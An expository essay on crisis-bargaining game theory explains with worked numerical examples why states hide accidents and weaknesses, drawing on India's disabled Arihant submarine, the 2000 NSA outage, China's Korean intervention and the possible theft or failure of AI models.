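# Crisis bargaining and the concealment of national weaknesses, from lost submarines to stolen AI models

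## What states know about themselves and what an accident changes

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states in which either side can turn to war if it dislikes the terms. Political scientists, who usually study it with game theory, have long argued that states know things about their own strength that their rivals do not, and can get better terms by misrepresenting it. The theory was developed around armies, threats and mobilisations, but a state's strength can also change through accidents, sabotage and thefts that its leaders did not choose. Governments sometimes hide such events, though it is unclear whether they do so for the reasons the theory gives. The answer matters for two newer kinds of event, the serious failure of an AI system and the theft of an AI model by a rival.

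India faced this kind of choice in 2017. That June, Chinese troops and bulldozers began extending a road into Doklam, a Himalayan plateau that both China and Bhutan claim. India sent troops at Bhutan's request, and the stand-off lasted until August. India's only submarine armed with nuclear missiles, the INS Arihant, was not working. It had probably been out of commission for at least ten months, according to the Lowy Institute's *India's rivalry with China, from the mountains to the sea* (2018).

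Sources quoted in ThePrint's *India's only nuclear armed submarine INS Arihant is back in the water* (2018) said that sea water had entered the submarine through an open hatch in late 2016, and that the damage was less than the navy first feared. Another Indian outlet doubted that such a boat would have an external hatch in that position. Mian, Ramana and Nayyar (2019) cite the original newspaper report in an article on submarine accidents, with a caveat about its accuracy. But nobody seems to dispute that the boat could not sail during the stand-off. India could admit this to China, say nothing, or hint that the Arihant was somewhere in the Bay of Bengal.

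### The terms of the bargaining

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay define a crisis bargaining game as any procedure that ends in either a peaceful settlement or an impasse that leads to war. They let either side veto a settlement at any stage, because no court enforces agreements between states.

Private information is what a state knows about its own strength, costs or plans and its rival does not. The Arihant's condition was private information as long as China did not know about it. Resolve is a state's willingness to bear the costs of fighting over an issue. It depends on how much the state cares about the issue as well as on how much the war would hurt. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, measures the costs of war relative to the value of the issue at stake. The Arihant's missiles had a range of only about 750 kilometres, so they were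 of little use against China from the boat's likely patrol areas. The Lowy Institute guesses that India wanted to send the submarine out mainly to signal resolve.

A state's reservation value is the worst peaceful settlement it would accept rather than fight. Fey and Ramsay count the whole disputed good as 1 and write a state's value for war as *p* − *c*, its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. In an invented example, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning and costs worth a tenth of the prize values war at 0.5, so it should refuse any smaller share. Its rival, with a 40 per cent chance and the same costs, should refuse anything below 0.3. Any division that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 suits both of them better than war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. If an accident cuts the first state's chance of winning to 50 per cent, its reservation value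 drops to 0.4 and the rival's rises to 0.4. The range then runs from 0.4 to 0.6, which is worse for the first state, though the rival will press for the better terms only if it knows about the accident.

Misrepresentation is any statement, silence or act meant to mislead a rival about a state's strength or resolve. Silence about the Arihant would count if India meant China to keep believing the submarine worked. A vulnerability is a condition that worsens the result a state can expect in a conflict or shows a rival where to strike.

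Accidents mostly change a state's strength rather than its resolve. A rise in a state's costs of fighting does not change what war is worth to its rival, but a fall in its chance of winning raises the rival's chance by the same amount. Each side's private information about strength therefore bears on what war is worth to the other. Fey and Ramsay show that when states are unsure only about each other's costs, some bargaining procedures avoid war altogether. When they are unsure about relative strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. A hidden accident adds to uncertainty about strength, which makes war harder to avoid through bargaining than uncertainty about costs does.

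This assumes that the state knows its own condition, and India's leaders may not have. According to the newspaper account that The Quint summarised, the political leadership heard about the Arihant's absence only after the stand-off had begun. Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a draft he labels extremely preliminary, models a leader who must rely on an intelligence agency that favours war more than the leader does to learn how strong the country is. The agency admits when the country is hopelessly weak, because it does not want a war that is certain to be lost, but it reports a middling country as strong. The leader then demands too much, and the rival, which knew the country's true strength all along, fights. Davis concedes that it is unusual for a rival to know more than the leader, and assumes it to isolate the effect. For accidents, the model suggests that moderate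 ones are the most likely to stay hidden inside a government, and a leader who has not heard of an accident cannot be bluffing about it.

### Three effects of a harmful event

A harmful event can lower a state's chance of winning a war, show the rival where to strike, and cast doubt on the state's competence. The same event often does all three, so it is hard to tell afterwards why the state kept it secret.

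In the arithmetic above, the accident lowers the victim's chance of winning. The victim has already suffered that loss, and telling the rival does not make it any bigger. But disclosure changes what the rival thinks it can demand, which gives the victim a bargaining reason to hide the loss.

Exposure works differently because the disclosure itself does the military damage. On 24 January 2000, the main computer network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, crashed and stayed down for about three days. Satellites kept collecting signals, but the computers that sorted them were down. *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy* (Drogin, 2000) reports that the director, Michael Hayden, told his staff, "Our adversaries cannot know that our intelligence capabilities have been crippled." Drogin describes no dispute with any particular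 country, but an adversary who knew about the crash could presumably have used those days to talk or move more freely. This is ordinary military secrecy, which a government would want even with nothing to negotiate.

Fearon lists the fear of becoming militarily vulnerable among the incentives to misrepresent, so the literature does not always draw the line here. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, gives a good reason to draw it. In the usual models, secrecy protects the weak, and strong states would prove their strength if they could. He describes an American Civil War siege in which the Union commander, John Wilder, refused to believe Confederate claims of overwhelming force. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered. When proof is that easy to provide, bluffing stops working, because a state that offers none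 effectively admits weakness.

Lindsey adds military plans to the model. A defender who guesses the attacker's plan and prepares for it cuts the attacker's chance of winning from *p* to *ap*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Both strong and weak states may now prefer to keep quiet and fight, even when producing proof takes no resources. This gives a rough test for real cases. A government that hides its successes along with its failures is probably protecting military secrets, while one that publicizes its successes and hides only its failures is more likely to be bargaining or embarrassed.

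An accident can make a rival doubt a state's competence in everything the rival cannot inspect, as well as in the system that failed. In 2024 a senior American defence official said that China's newest nuclear-powered attack submarine had sunk beside a pier while under construction (Copp, 2024, *New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank during construction, US official says*). The boat had never gone to sea, so its loss took little or nothing from the strength China could have used that summer. But the official, in a report carried by ThePrint, spoke of "obvious questions about training standards and equipment quality" and of deeper ones about corruption in China's defence industry. American officials had their own reasons to talk this way about a rival. Still, if a rival comes to believe that the rest of a fleet is as badly built as one boat, it will expect to do better in a war and will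 demand more in bargaining. A state therefore has a reason to hide accidents that cast doubt on its competence, and that reason can be strong even when the direct loss is tiny.

The NSA's outage suggests that a weakness can still embarrass a state once it is of little use to an adversary. The outage stayed secret until the network was running again. ABC broke the story on Saturday 29 January, and the agency admitted the failure in a statement the same day, saying that collection had continued throughout. Two days later, Hayden (2000), in *Message from the Director re*, thanked the staff for handling the matter with "extreme caution". By then an adversary could do little with the news, but the damage to the agency's reputation was just beginning. One official who had been briefed asked Drogin, "Do you know a modern company that goes off-line for four days?"

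### Four questions to ask of any event

Whether a state has a bargaining reason to hide an event depends on whether the event weakens that state or strengthens its rival, how long the effect lasts, whether the rival can see the event, and whether the state knows if the rival has seen it.

Weakening the victim and strengthening the rival can shift each side's odds of winning a war by the same amount, but they differ in which side has the private information. The victim normally learns about its own broken submarine first, whereas a rival that has gained a new capability knows about it before the victim does and may be the one with something to hide.

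The longer a state takes to recover from an accident, the longer it has to keep the loss secret. The NSA needed about three days to recover, and the Indian navy needed most of a year. If engineers can finish the repair before the dispute comes to a head, staying silent may do the state little harm, and the question of bargaining may never arise. If the loss outlasts the crisis, the rival has time to discover and exploit it.

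How visible an accident is depends a good deal on the physical evidence it leaves. Satellites photographed the cranes needed to lift the Chinese submarine from the riverbed, which revealed that it had sunk. A software failure would be harder to detect this way because it requires no salvage equipment.

A state that has an accident may not know what its rival has seen. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) treats uncertainty about what an adversary believes as a separate problem from uncertainty about its aims or capabilities and from poor observation of its actions. A state that wrongly thinks its accident is still secret may deny it to a rival that has photographs. The denial then hides nothing and shows the rival that the state lies. China's embassy in Washington took less risk by saying it was "not familiar with the situation".

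Applying the questions to the newer cases requires two terms from AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes long and expensive training, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model, given enough suitable chips. The owner's copy still works. Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. A rival sends the original model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This copies some of the original's abilities without its weights, and the rival needs only the access that an ordinary customer has.

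Here is how four events fare on the questions:

- A lost submarine weakens its owner for as long as a replacement takes, and the rival may or may not notice the wreck or the search for it, which leaves the owner guessing.
- Sabotaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, set the victim back by months or years, and a rival that did the sabotage knows that it struck without necessarily knowing how much it broke, while the victim can often guess who was responsible.
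- A failed AI system weakens the state that relies on it until engineers repair or replace it, which could take hours or many months, and since the failure may leave no trace outside a data centre, the rival may see nothing and the victim may have no way to check.
- Copied model weights strengthen the rival and leave the victim's model intact, for as long as the model is better than what the rival could build alone, and a rival that did the copying knows all about it while the victim may not know that anything has happened.

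### What the evidence can show

Formal models can show whether hiding an accident follows from stated assumptions about what each side wants and knows, but not that any government acted for that reason. Their results can also be fragile. Fey and Ramsay complain that the field resembles a collection of "theoretical anecdotes", in which a small change to who makes offers, or when, can overturn a conclusion. Real crises have no fixed rules of procedure to settle which version is right. Fey and Ramsay's remedy is the revelation principle, a theorem that any equilibrium outcome of any bargaining procedure can also occur under a simple one in which each side finds it best to report its private information truthfully. If no truthful procedure avoids war, then no procedure does. Results obtained this way apply to many kinds of crisis but are less informative about any particular one.

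Analysts who write about AI rivalry predict what governments will do after a setback, but most of their predictions are untested. Experiments can test some of them, because a researcher can make one player weak, hold everything else constant and count how often that player hides the weakness. But the players are people with modest stakes or language models with none, so the results may not apply to a cabinet in a crisis.

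Archival documents come closest to revealing motive. Hayden's message to his staff is an internal document about a real failure, written within days of it, and the NSA released it in 2012 with parts blacked out. Such documents are scarce, and they over-represent secrets that someone eventually disclosed. The record of AI incidents and thefts up to December 2026 is even more skewed in this way, because there has been little time for secrets to leak or archives to open. It can establish what companies and governments chose to disclose, and to whom, but the absence of a reported incident could mean either that nothing happened or that someone successfully hid it.

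## Why a weakened state gains by passing for a healthy one

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, and both know this before it starts. They could agree beforehand on something close to the division a war would produce and save the lives and the money. Fearon treats this waste as the central puzzle about war and complains that the usual explanations don't address why states fail to find a settlement that both prefer to war. For example, scholars often say that two states fought because each expected to gain more than it would lose, which at most explains why each preferred war to the situation it was in.

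Fearon models two states, A and B, bargaining over a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes the whole prize, and the war costs the two sides *cA* and *cB*. War is therefore worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B. A settlement gives A a share *x* and B the remaining 1 − *x*. A prefers the settlement to war if *x* is more than *p* − *cA*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *cB*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. The bargaining range therefore runs from *p* − *cA* to *p* + *cB*. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, the total cost of the war, so whenever war is costly there is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

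His argument so far requires three assumptions. Both states must accept that there is one true probability that A would win, even if their estimates differ. Neither may be fond of gambling, which means that each likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the prize must be divisible, so that some settlement always falls inside the range.

Fearon thinks all three assumptions are mild, although he allows that Hitler may have been the kind of gambler they exclude. Divisibility looks the most doubtful. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne cannot be divided. Fearon replies that states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns.

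Powell (2006) gives a neater answer in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states that cannot divide a prize could draw lots for it, with A's chance of winning set at *p*. A would then expect *p* instead of *p* − *cA*, and B would expect 1 − *p* instead of 1 − *p* − *cB*, so both would do better than by fighting. But the loser would still have its army and could refuse to hand over the prize. For Powell, the obstacle is therefore that nobody can make the states keep such an agreement.

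### Why ignorance alone does not explain war

If a bargain exists, the obvious reason states would miss it is that they misjudge each other. Fearon gives the example of two players dividing $100, who can fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If both are certain they would win, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

But he does not think this is enough. Rational leaders who have the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something the other does not, and both would gain by sharing it, because that would show them where the bargaining range lies. The same goes for resolve. He asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

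On 18 July 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, told his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador to Russia that the Russian government would not put up with threats or military action against Serbia. The Russians meant it, but they would have said much the same if they had been bluffing, so the warning did little to change German minds.

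States want to avoid the losses of war, which gives them a reason to be honest, but they also want good terms, which gives them a reason to look stronger or more determined than they are. A rival that understands this second motive will discount what they say. Fearon argues that private information leads to war only when states can also gain by misrepresenting it.

### A hidden accident in numbers

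An invented example shows how much a state can gain by hiding an accident. State A makes a final demand for a share of a prize worth 1, and state B either accepts or fights, a procedure Fearon also uses for much of his analysis. B's probability of winning a war is 0.5 if its forces are healthy, but only 0.3 if it has had a serious accident that it has kept secret. War costs each side 0.1.

A healthy B values war at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it accepts any share of at least 0.4. A damaged B values war at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it accepts any share of at least 0.2. If A knew which B it faced, it would demand 0.6 from a healthy B and 0.8 from a damaged one, and B would accept. Since A does not know, it has to choose between demanding 0.6, which either B would accept, and risking a demand of 0.8, which a healthy B would reject.

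| A's demand | If B is healthy | If B is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts; A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | B accepts; A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 |
| 0.8 | B fights; A expects 0.4, B expects 0.4 | B accepts; A gets 0.8, B gets 0.2 |

Only demands of 0.6 and 0.8 are worth making. A demand between them provokes a healthy B just as 0.8 does, but gains less from a damaged B.

Let *q* be the probability that A assigns to the accident. The gamble is worth 0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.4*q* to A, which exceeds 0.6 only when *q* is above one half. So A demands 0.8 if it thinks the accident is more than 50 per cent likely, and 0.6 otherwise.

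Suppose A thinks B is unlikely to be damaged. If B is damaged, it gets a share of 0.4 by saying nothing and 0.2 by admitting the accident. The extra 0.2 comes out of what A could have had, and there is no war. Weak and strong states behave alike, so a rival cannot tell them apart. Game theorists call this pooling.

Now suppose A thinks damage is more likely than not, and so demands 0.8. A damaged B gets 0.2 whether it keeps quiet or admits the damage. Only a healthy B fights. It expects 0.4 from war, the same as it would have accepted in a settlement. The misunderstanding therefore hurts only A, which gets 0.4 instead of the 0.6 it could have had by settling.

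Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?*, a short teaching summary, says that weak states always have an incentive to bluff. In this example, a bluff never leaves a weak state worse off, but it helps only while the rival thinks the state is probably healthy. A government deciding whether to hide an accident therefore needs to guess how much its rival already suspects. If Chinese intelligence noticed that the Arihant was not going to sea, India's silence would have become less useful each month.

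The tipping point also depends on how bad the accident is. If *C* is the two sides' combined losses from fighting and *d* is the amount by which the accident lowers B's chance of winning, A plays safe as long as *q* is no higher than *C*/(*C* + *d*). With the numbers above, that is 0.2/0.4, or one half. If a worse accident cuts B's chance from 0.5 to 0.1, hiding it is worth 0.4 to B instead of 0.2, but A starts to gamble once it thinks damage is more than one-third likely. So the accidents a state would most like to hide are also those for which its rival needs the least suspicion before pressing harder. Smaller losses from fighting lower the tipping point too. If each side lost only 0.05 by fighting, A would start to gamble above one third even with the original accident.

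### Why talk does not help

B might try to settle the matter by announcing that its forces are fine. But if A believed such announcements and demanded 0.6 after hearing one, a damaged B would make the announcement as readily as a healthy B, so A would have no reason to believe it. Fearon proves a general version of this result for the case where A is unsure about B's costs of fighting. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk of war is the same as if B could not speak. The argument also applies to the accident, because a damaged B always prefers whichever statement brings the smaller demand.

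A state can show its strength through a costly signal, which is an act that a weaker state would not find worth copying. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that leaders would be punished at home for breaking. Several of these work partly because they make war more likely, which deters a weak state more than a strong one, so a state may have to run a real risk of war to be believed. Staying silent also stops helping a weak state if healthy states can prove their health, as the Confederates proved their strength by letting Wilder count their guns.

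Japan in 1904 was in roughly the position of the healthy B. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat it, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to well over 1, which can eliminate the bargaining range. Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria through 1903, but Russia made no real concessions because it believed Japan would not dare to fight.

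According to Fearon, the Japanese government knew its own army much better than any European power did, except perhaps its ally Britain, and it had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe its statements about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A strong state may therefore put up with looking weak, a preference that Branislav Slantchev has since studied.

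Fearon acknowledges a gap in the evidence. If private information about strength often mattered, the diplomatic record should show leaders concluding from a rival's firmness that their own side is less likely to win than they had thought. He knows of no clear instance, although leaders very often revise their view of a rival's resolve. Pooling might partly explain this, since a rival can't infer strength from a tough stance if weak states adopt it too. But leaders may also judge a rival's forces mostly from intelligence and hardly at all from its bargaining behaviour. In that case, an accident would stay hidden or be discovered through spies and satellites, and the victim's conduct in negotiations would make little difference.

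### What holds under any way of bargaining

Bargaining by final demand is harsh on B and rare in real crises. Fey and Ramsay show how much of the example still holds when the two sides can bargain in any way, provided that either can refuse a settlement and fight.

They show that any bargaining procedure under which war never happens must give every type of a state the same expected settlement, whether the state is strong or weak, resolute or timid. If a healthy B could expect better terms than a damaged one, a damaged B would act as if it were healthy, because it would run no risk of having to fight. A state can therefore turn greater strength or resolve into a better expected result only under procedures that carry some risk of war. This means the gain from hiding an accident does not depend on the bargaining taking the form of a final demand.

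Such a procedure may not exist, and here uncertainty about costs differs from uncertainty about strength. If the accident in the example instead leaves B's chance of winning at 0.5 but raises its cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.3, the least that B will accept is still 0.4 if it is healthy and 0.2 if it is damaged. Under a final demand, A therefore makes the same calculation as before and starts to gamble at the same level of suspicion.

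But an arbitrator could now end the dispute by proposing an even split. A values war at 0.4 whatever has happened to B, and B values it at 0.4 or less, so both accept. The arbitrator does not need to know about the accident. More generally, when the odds of winning are common knowledge and only the costs are private, a settlement that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning leaves both better off than war would.

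In the original example, the accident also raises A's value for war, from 0.4 against a healthy B to 0.6 against a damaged one, for an average of 0.4 + 0.2*q*. A fixed division of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would still satisfy everyone at any level of suspicion. So the war in that example happened because the procedure let A make a final demand, and a better procedure would have avoided it.

Suppose the cost of war falls to 0.05 for each side and A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to be damaged. A healthy B needs 0.45, and a damaged B must get the same. A's average chance of winning is 0.62, so it expects 0.57 from war. The two claims add up to 1.02, which is more than there is to divide, so no arbitrator or sequence of offers can rule out war.

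Fey and Ramsay show that if only B has private information, reliable peace requires the joint cost of war to be at least as large as the gap between A's average chance of winning and its chance against the strongest B. Here the gap is 0.12 and the joint cost is 0.10, which leaves a shortfall of 0.02. A third country or an international organisation could cover it by adding 0.02 to what the two sides divide, but when the joint cost of war is low and strength is very uncertain, the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

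Fey and Ramsay also find that a stronger type of state never does worse than a weaker one and that, when the uncertainty is about strength, the weakest types are the least likely to end up at war. These results imply that a state that has hidden an accident would fight no more often than a healthy one, and usually less often. They report that their main results still hold when the two sides can fight for a while and then return to negotiating.

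The results assume that both sides start from the same estimate of how likely each type is, which limits how far the results apply to accidents. This assumption is plausible for submarines or aircraft, which have long accident records. It is much less plausible for a new kind of military system, where the owner and its rival could disagree widely about how often things go wrong.

### When the weakness will pass

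In the cases so far, A would have avoided war if it had known about the accident. Powell points out that this follows from an assumption in most models of private information, that fully informed states never fight. He thinks the assumption produces a strange reading of history. Britain was unsure about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, but it grew more willing to fight as it learned more about them, because it concluded that it could not satisfy Germany. He makes a similar point about long civil wars, in which the two sides usually know each other well after a few years but keep fighting.

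Powell's alternative explanation, which Fearon also gives, is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Temporary weakness is a clear example. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 1. A war in the first period settles both prizes, and A loses 0.1 by fighting it. B has had an accident that both sides know about, but B will have recovered by the second period. B makes the offer in that period, and will offer A only what A could then expect from fighting.

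Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and a 0.3 chance after B recovers. The prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and A's losses from fighting are 0.1. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.9 in each period minus those losses, or 1.7 in total. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second, A can expect only 0.2 from a war, so B offers it 0.2. A attacks because peace is worth at most 1.2 to it, less than the 1.7 it expects from war.

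B would gladly promise more. If war costs B 0.1 as well, being attacked now leaves it with 0.1 of each of the two prizes minus that cost, for a total of 0.1, so it would prefer almost any settlement. But the promise has to cover the second period, when B will be strong enough to ignore it.

Peace is possible if the swing is smaller. If A's chance of winning is 0.7 now and 0.5 later, war now is worth 1.3 to A. Peace can give A as much as 1 in the first period and 0.4 in the second, or 1.4 in total. B has to give up at least 0.9 of the first prize to avoid war, which is a heavy loss but can give it enough time to recover.

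Who makes the later offer can matter. If A made a final demand in the second period, it could push B down to B's own value for war and keep the rest. With chances of 0.9 and 0.3, A would get 0.4 of the second prize instead of 0.2. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4 to A, still less than the 1.7 from war. But if A's chance fell from 0.7 to 0.3, war now would be worth 1.3, and peace would be worth at most 1.2 if B made the later offer and up to 1.4 if A did. In Fearon's own model, the state that is gaining strength makes the later demands.

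Powell's general condition avoids the issue by assuming the declining state gets everything except what the rising state could secure by force. Even then, bargaining can break down if the shift in what each side can secure by fighting is larger than what they jointly save by staying at peace, which requires a large and fast shift.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival is strong, not because it expects to be attacked later. He sees some of this motive in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, when its leaders feared the growth of Russian power, though he thinks the fear probably combined with private information rather than causing the war by itself. Some writers on AI rivalry apply similar reasoning to preventive attacks on a rival's AI project.

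All this makes secrecy more valuable to a state that has had an accident, and it reverses the link between secrecy and war. In the earlier case, A's chance of winning is 0.9 now and 0.3 after B recovers. If A does not know about the accident, it thinks its chance is 0.3 throughout. It then values war at only 0.5 across both periods and has no reason to hurry. A will settle for about 0.3 of the first prize, and B, once recovered, will keep 0.8 of the second. If A learns the truth during the first period, it attacks, and no concession by B can stop it. In the example with a single prize, war was a danger because a healthy state could not show that it was healthy. In this case, war starts because A discovers a real weakness, and B can preserve the peace by keeping the secret until it finishes its repairs.

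The size of this effect depends on how much an accident changes the odds. One broken submarine is unlikely to take a state from even odds to near-certain defeat, with a full recovery once it is repaired. Such a swing is more plausible when the failure is in a system that many others depend on, such as a warning network or a command system, but the failure would have to last long enough for a rival to discover it, prepare and strike.

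In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) objects that states can often bargain over the sources of their strength as well as the prize. For example, they create demilitarised zones and give up weapons programmes. In his model, where both sides are fully informed, shifts in power never lead to war when such bargains are available. In the example, B could offer to leave part of the damage unrepaired. To make peace as good as war for A, B would have to stop its recovery while A still had a 0.8 chance of winning.

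A deal to limit repairs might work for a fortress or a stretch of border, which inspectors can visit. It works poorly for a hidden accident, because the weakened state cannot propose the deal without admitting that it has something to repair, and its rival would then have to check that the repairs were not continuing in secret. Unless the weakened state trusts that the deal will hold, it does better to say nothing and repair as fast as it can.

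The commitment models also imply that a recovering state will avoid conflict until it is strong again. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that some weak but rising states have gone to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A rival that detects an accident therefore cannot safely assume that the damaged state will be cautious during repairs.

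## When a state prefers to look weak or to reveal what it has

A state that hides an accident wants to look stronger than it is. States also hide strength. According to Fearon, a state that shows what it can do may become easier to attack, lose the chance of a successful first strike, or look like the aggressor.

In July 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria's plans against Serbia because he worried about looking like the aggressor. He expected the truth to weaken Social Democratic support at home and turn British opinion against Germany. He avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

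Fearon thought the military reasons for hiding strength might explain some disagreements about relative power, but he wrote in 1995 that nobody had worked out the logic. The difficulty is that in most bargaining models, a strong state gets better terms once its rival knows it is strong. Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness* (2010), gives conditions under which a strong state would accept worse terms to keep its rival from learning its strength.

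### Demanding less than strength would justify

In Slantchev's model, state B knows whether it is strong or weak, but its rival, state A, does not. B demands a share of a prize worth 1, and A accepts or refuses. Refusal means war, but A can first arm, at a cost *k2*, to lower B's chance of winning. A decides whether to arm after seeing B's demand, so if the demand reveals that B is strong, A can arm in response.

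An invented example gives B these chances of winning:

| | A does not arm | A arms |
|---|---|---|
| B is weak | *wn* = 0.4 | *wa* = 0.35 |
| B is strong | *sn* = 0.8 | *sa* = 0.5 |

Slantchev assumes that *wn* − *wa* < *k2* < *sn* − *sa*, which means that arming is worth its cost against a strong B but not against a weak one. The condition holds if *k2* is 0.15, because arming lowers a weak B's chances by 0.05 and a strong B's by 0.3.

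Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B being strong after hearing the demand. Arming improves A's chances by an average of 0.3*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), or 0.05 + 0.25*q*, which exceeds the cost of 0.15 when *q* is above 0.4. In general, A arms when *q* is above (*k2* − (*wn* − *wa*)) / ((*sn* − *sa*) − (*wn* − *wa*)).

Suppose that war also reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If A is sure that B is weak, it expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting without arming, so B can demand at most 0.5. If A is sure that B is strong, it would arm and expect 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.25, so B can demand up to 0.75. If A is unsure, B can demand at most 0.66 without pushing A into arming, because A expects 0.34 from war when its suspicion is exactly 0.4.

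Slantchev focuses on an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. In it, a weak B always demands 0.66, while a strong B sometimes demands 0.75 and sometimes 0.66. A accepts a demand for 0.66 but refuses 0.75 about 26 per cent of the time, because otherwise a weak B would demand 0.75 too. When A refuses, it arms before fighting. That war is worth only 0.4 to a strong B, so demanding 0.75 gets it 0.66 on average, and it loses nothing by demanding 0.66 instead.

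A's suspicion limits how often strong states can do this. If A starts out thinking that strength and weakness are equally likely, a strong B can copy the modest demand two-thirds of the time. Out of a hundred possible opponents, fifty are weak and about thirty-three are strong ones in disguise, which leaves A's suspicion at 40 per cent. If A starts out 80 per cent sure that B is strong, only one strong state in six can hide among the weak. (Slantchev's text describes this relationship the other way round, but his formula gives the direction described here.)

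Slantchev finds that strong states pretend to be weak less often when surprise is worth more to them. If a strong B's chance of winning against an unprepared A rises from 0.8 to 0.9, A starts to arm when it sees a 29 per cent chance that B is strong, instead of 40, because being unprepared has become more dangerous. If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong B can then copy the weak only 40 per cent of the time, down from two-thirds.

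The weak state benefits when strong states sometimes make the modest demand too. If strong states always made the larger demand, A would recognise the modest one as a sign of weakness and concede only 0.5. A would also have to refuse the larger demand at least half the time to discourage bluffing. Slantchev suspects that democracies are stuck in roughly this position, because open political debate makes it hard for their leaders to hide how willing they are to fight. This makes their threats more believable, but it also lets rivals see when they are unwilling to fight.

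### China's hidden entry into Korea

With these numbers, a strong state that hides its strength gets a peaceful settlement, so it never uses the surprise. It would do slightly better if A refused, since it expects 0.7 from fighting an unprepared rival and 0.66 from the settlement, but it would hide its strength even if A were certain to accept. If the strong state would rather fight even a prepared rival than accept the modest share, it will make the modest demand only if A might refuse and fight unprepared. Suppose a weak B has a 0.2 chance of winning against an unprepared A and 0.15 against a prepared one, while a strong B has chances of 0.9 and 0.7. Arming reduces A's payoff by 0.08, and war reduces each side's by 0.05. The modest demand is now 0.39, while a strong B expects 0.65 from fighting a prepared A and 0.85 from fighting an unprepared one. A refuses the modest demand a little under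 60 per cent of the time, without arming, but it almost always refuses an openly strong demand, and arms.

Slantchev wrote the model to explain what China did in the autumn of 1950. United Nations forces, mostly American and South Korean, had beaten the North Korean army and were deciding whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify Korea. China wanted to stop them. It issued propaganda statements, sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel that it knew the Americans distrusted, and at one point said that South Korean troops could cross if American troops did not. In late November, American headquarters in the Far East estimated that China had no more than about 70,000 "volunteers" in Korea, facing more than 440,000 UN troops. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas.

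China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched by roundabout mountain roads and hid their equipment during the day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man froze when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who did not. China's counter-attack shattered the UN offensive. Hiding the troops gave China surprise, but it also gave up any prospect of deterring the attack. The strategist Thomas Schelling later found the secrecy hard to explain, since entering early and openly might have persuaded the UN command to stop halfway up the peninsula.

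Slantchev argues that if China had prepared openly and deterrence had failed, it could have lost the war. American aircraft might have destroyed its troops before they reached the front, and the United States might have sent more forces. China's demand, which applied only to American troops, resembles the modest demand in the model, and the American reaction resembles an unprepared rival's refusal.

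The Chinese case fits the argument less well than it seems to. Slantchev allows that by the time Mao decided to intervene, China may not have been able to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If so, China had little to gain from showing its strength, and ordinary military secrecy is enough to explain why it concealed that strength. Historians also disagree about whether China was eager to fight and whether the Americans dismissed threats that were credible.

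Slantchev also builds a second version of the model in which both sides choose how hard to fight, and strong states still gain by looking weak. But when a strong state would rather fight than accept the modest settlement, as his account of Korea requires, he cannot construct an equilibrium in which it pretends to be weak. He suspects that this comes from the particular formula he uses for the chance of winning a war.

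Lindsey points out that the pretence would disappear if a strong B could prove its strength without effort or risk, because A would then concede 0.75 in the first example without a fight. China could hardly do this, because it would have had to expose its army to American aircraft. Lindsey's own model also covers cases where proof takes little effort or risk, since a state in that model can value secrecy about its plans more than a good settlement.

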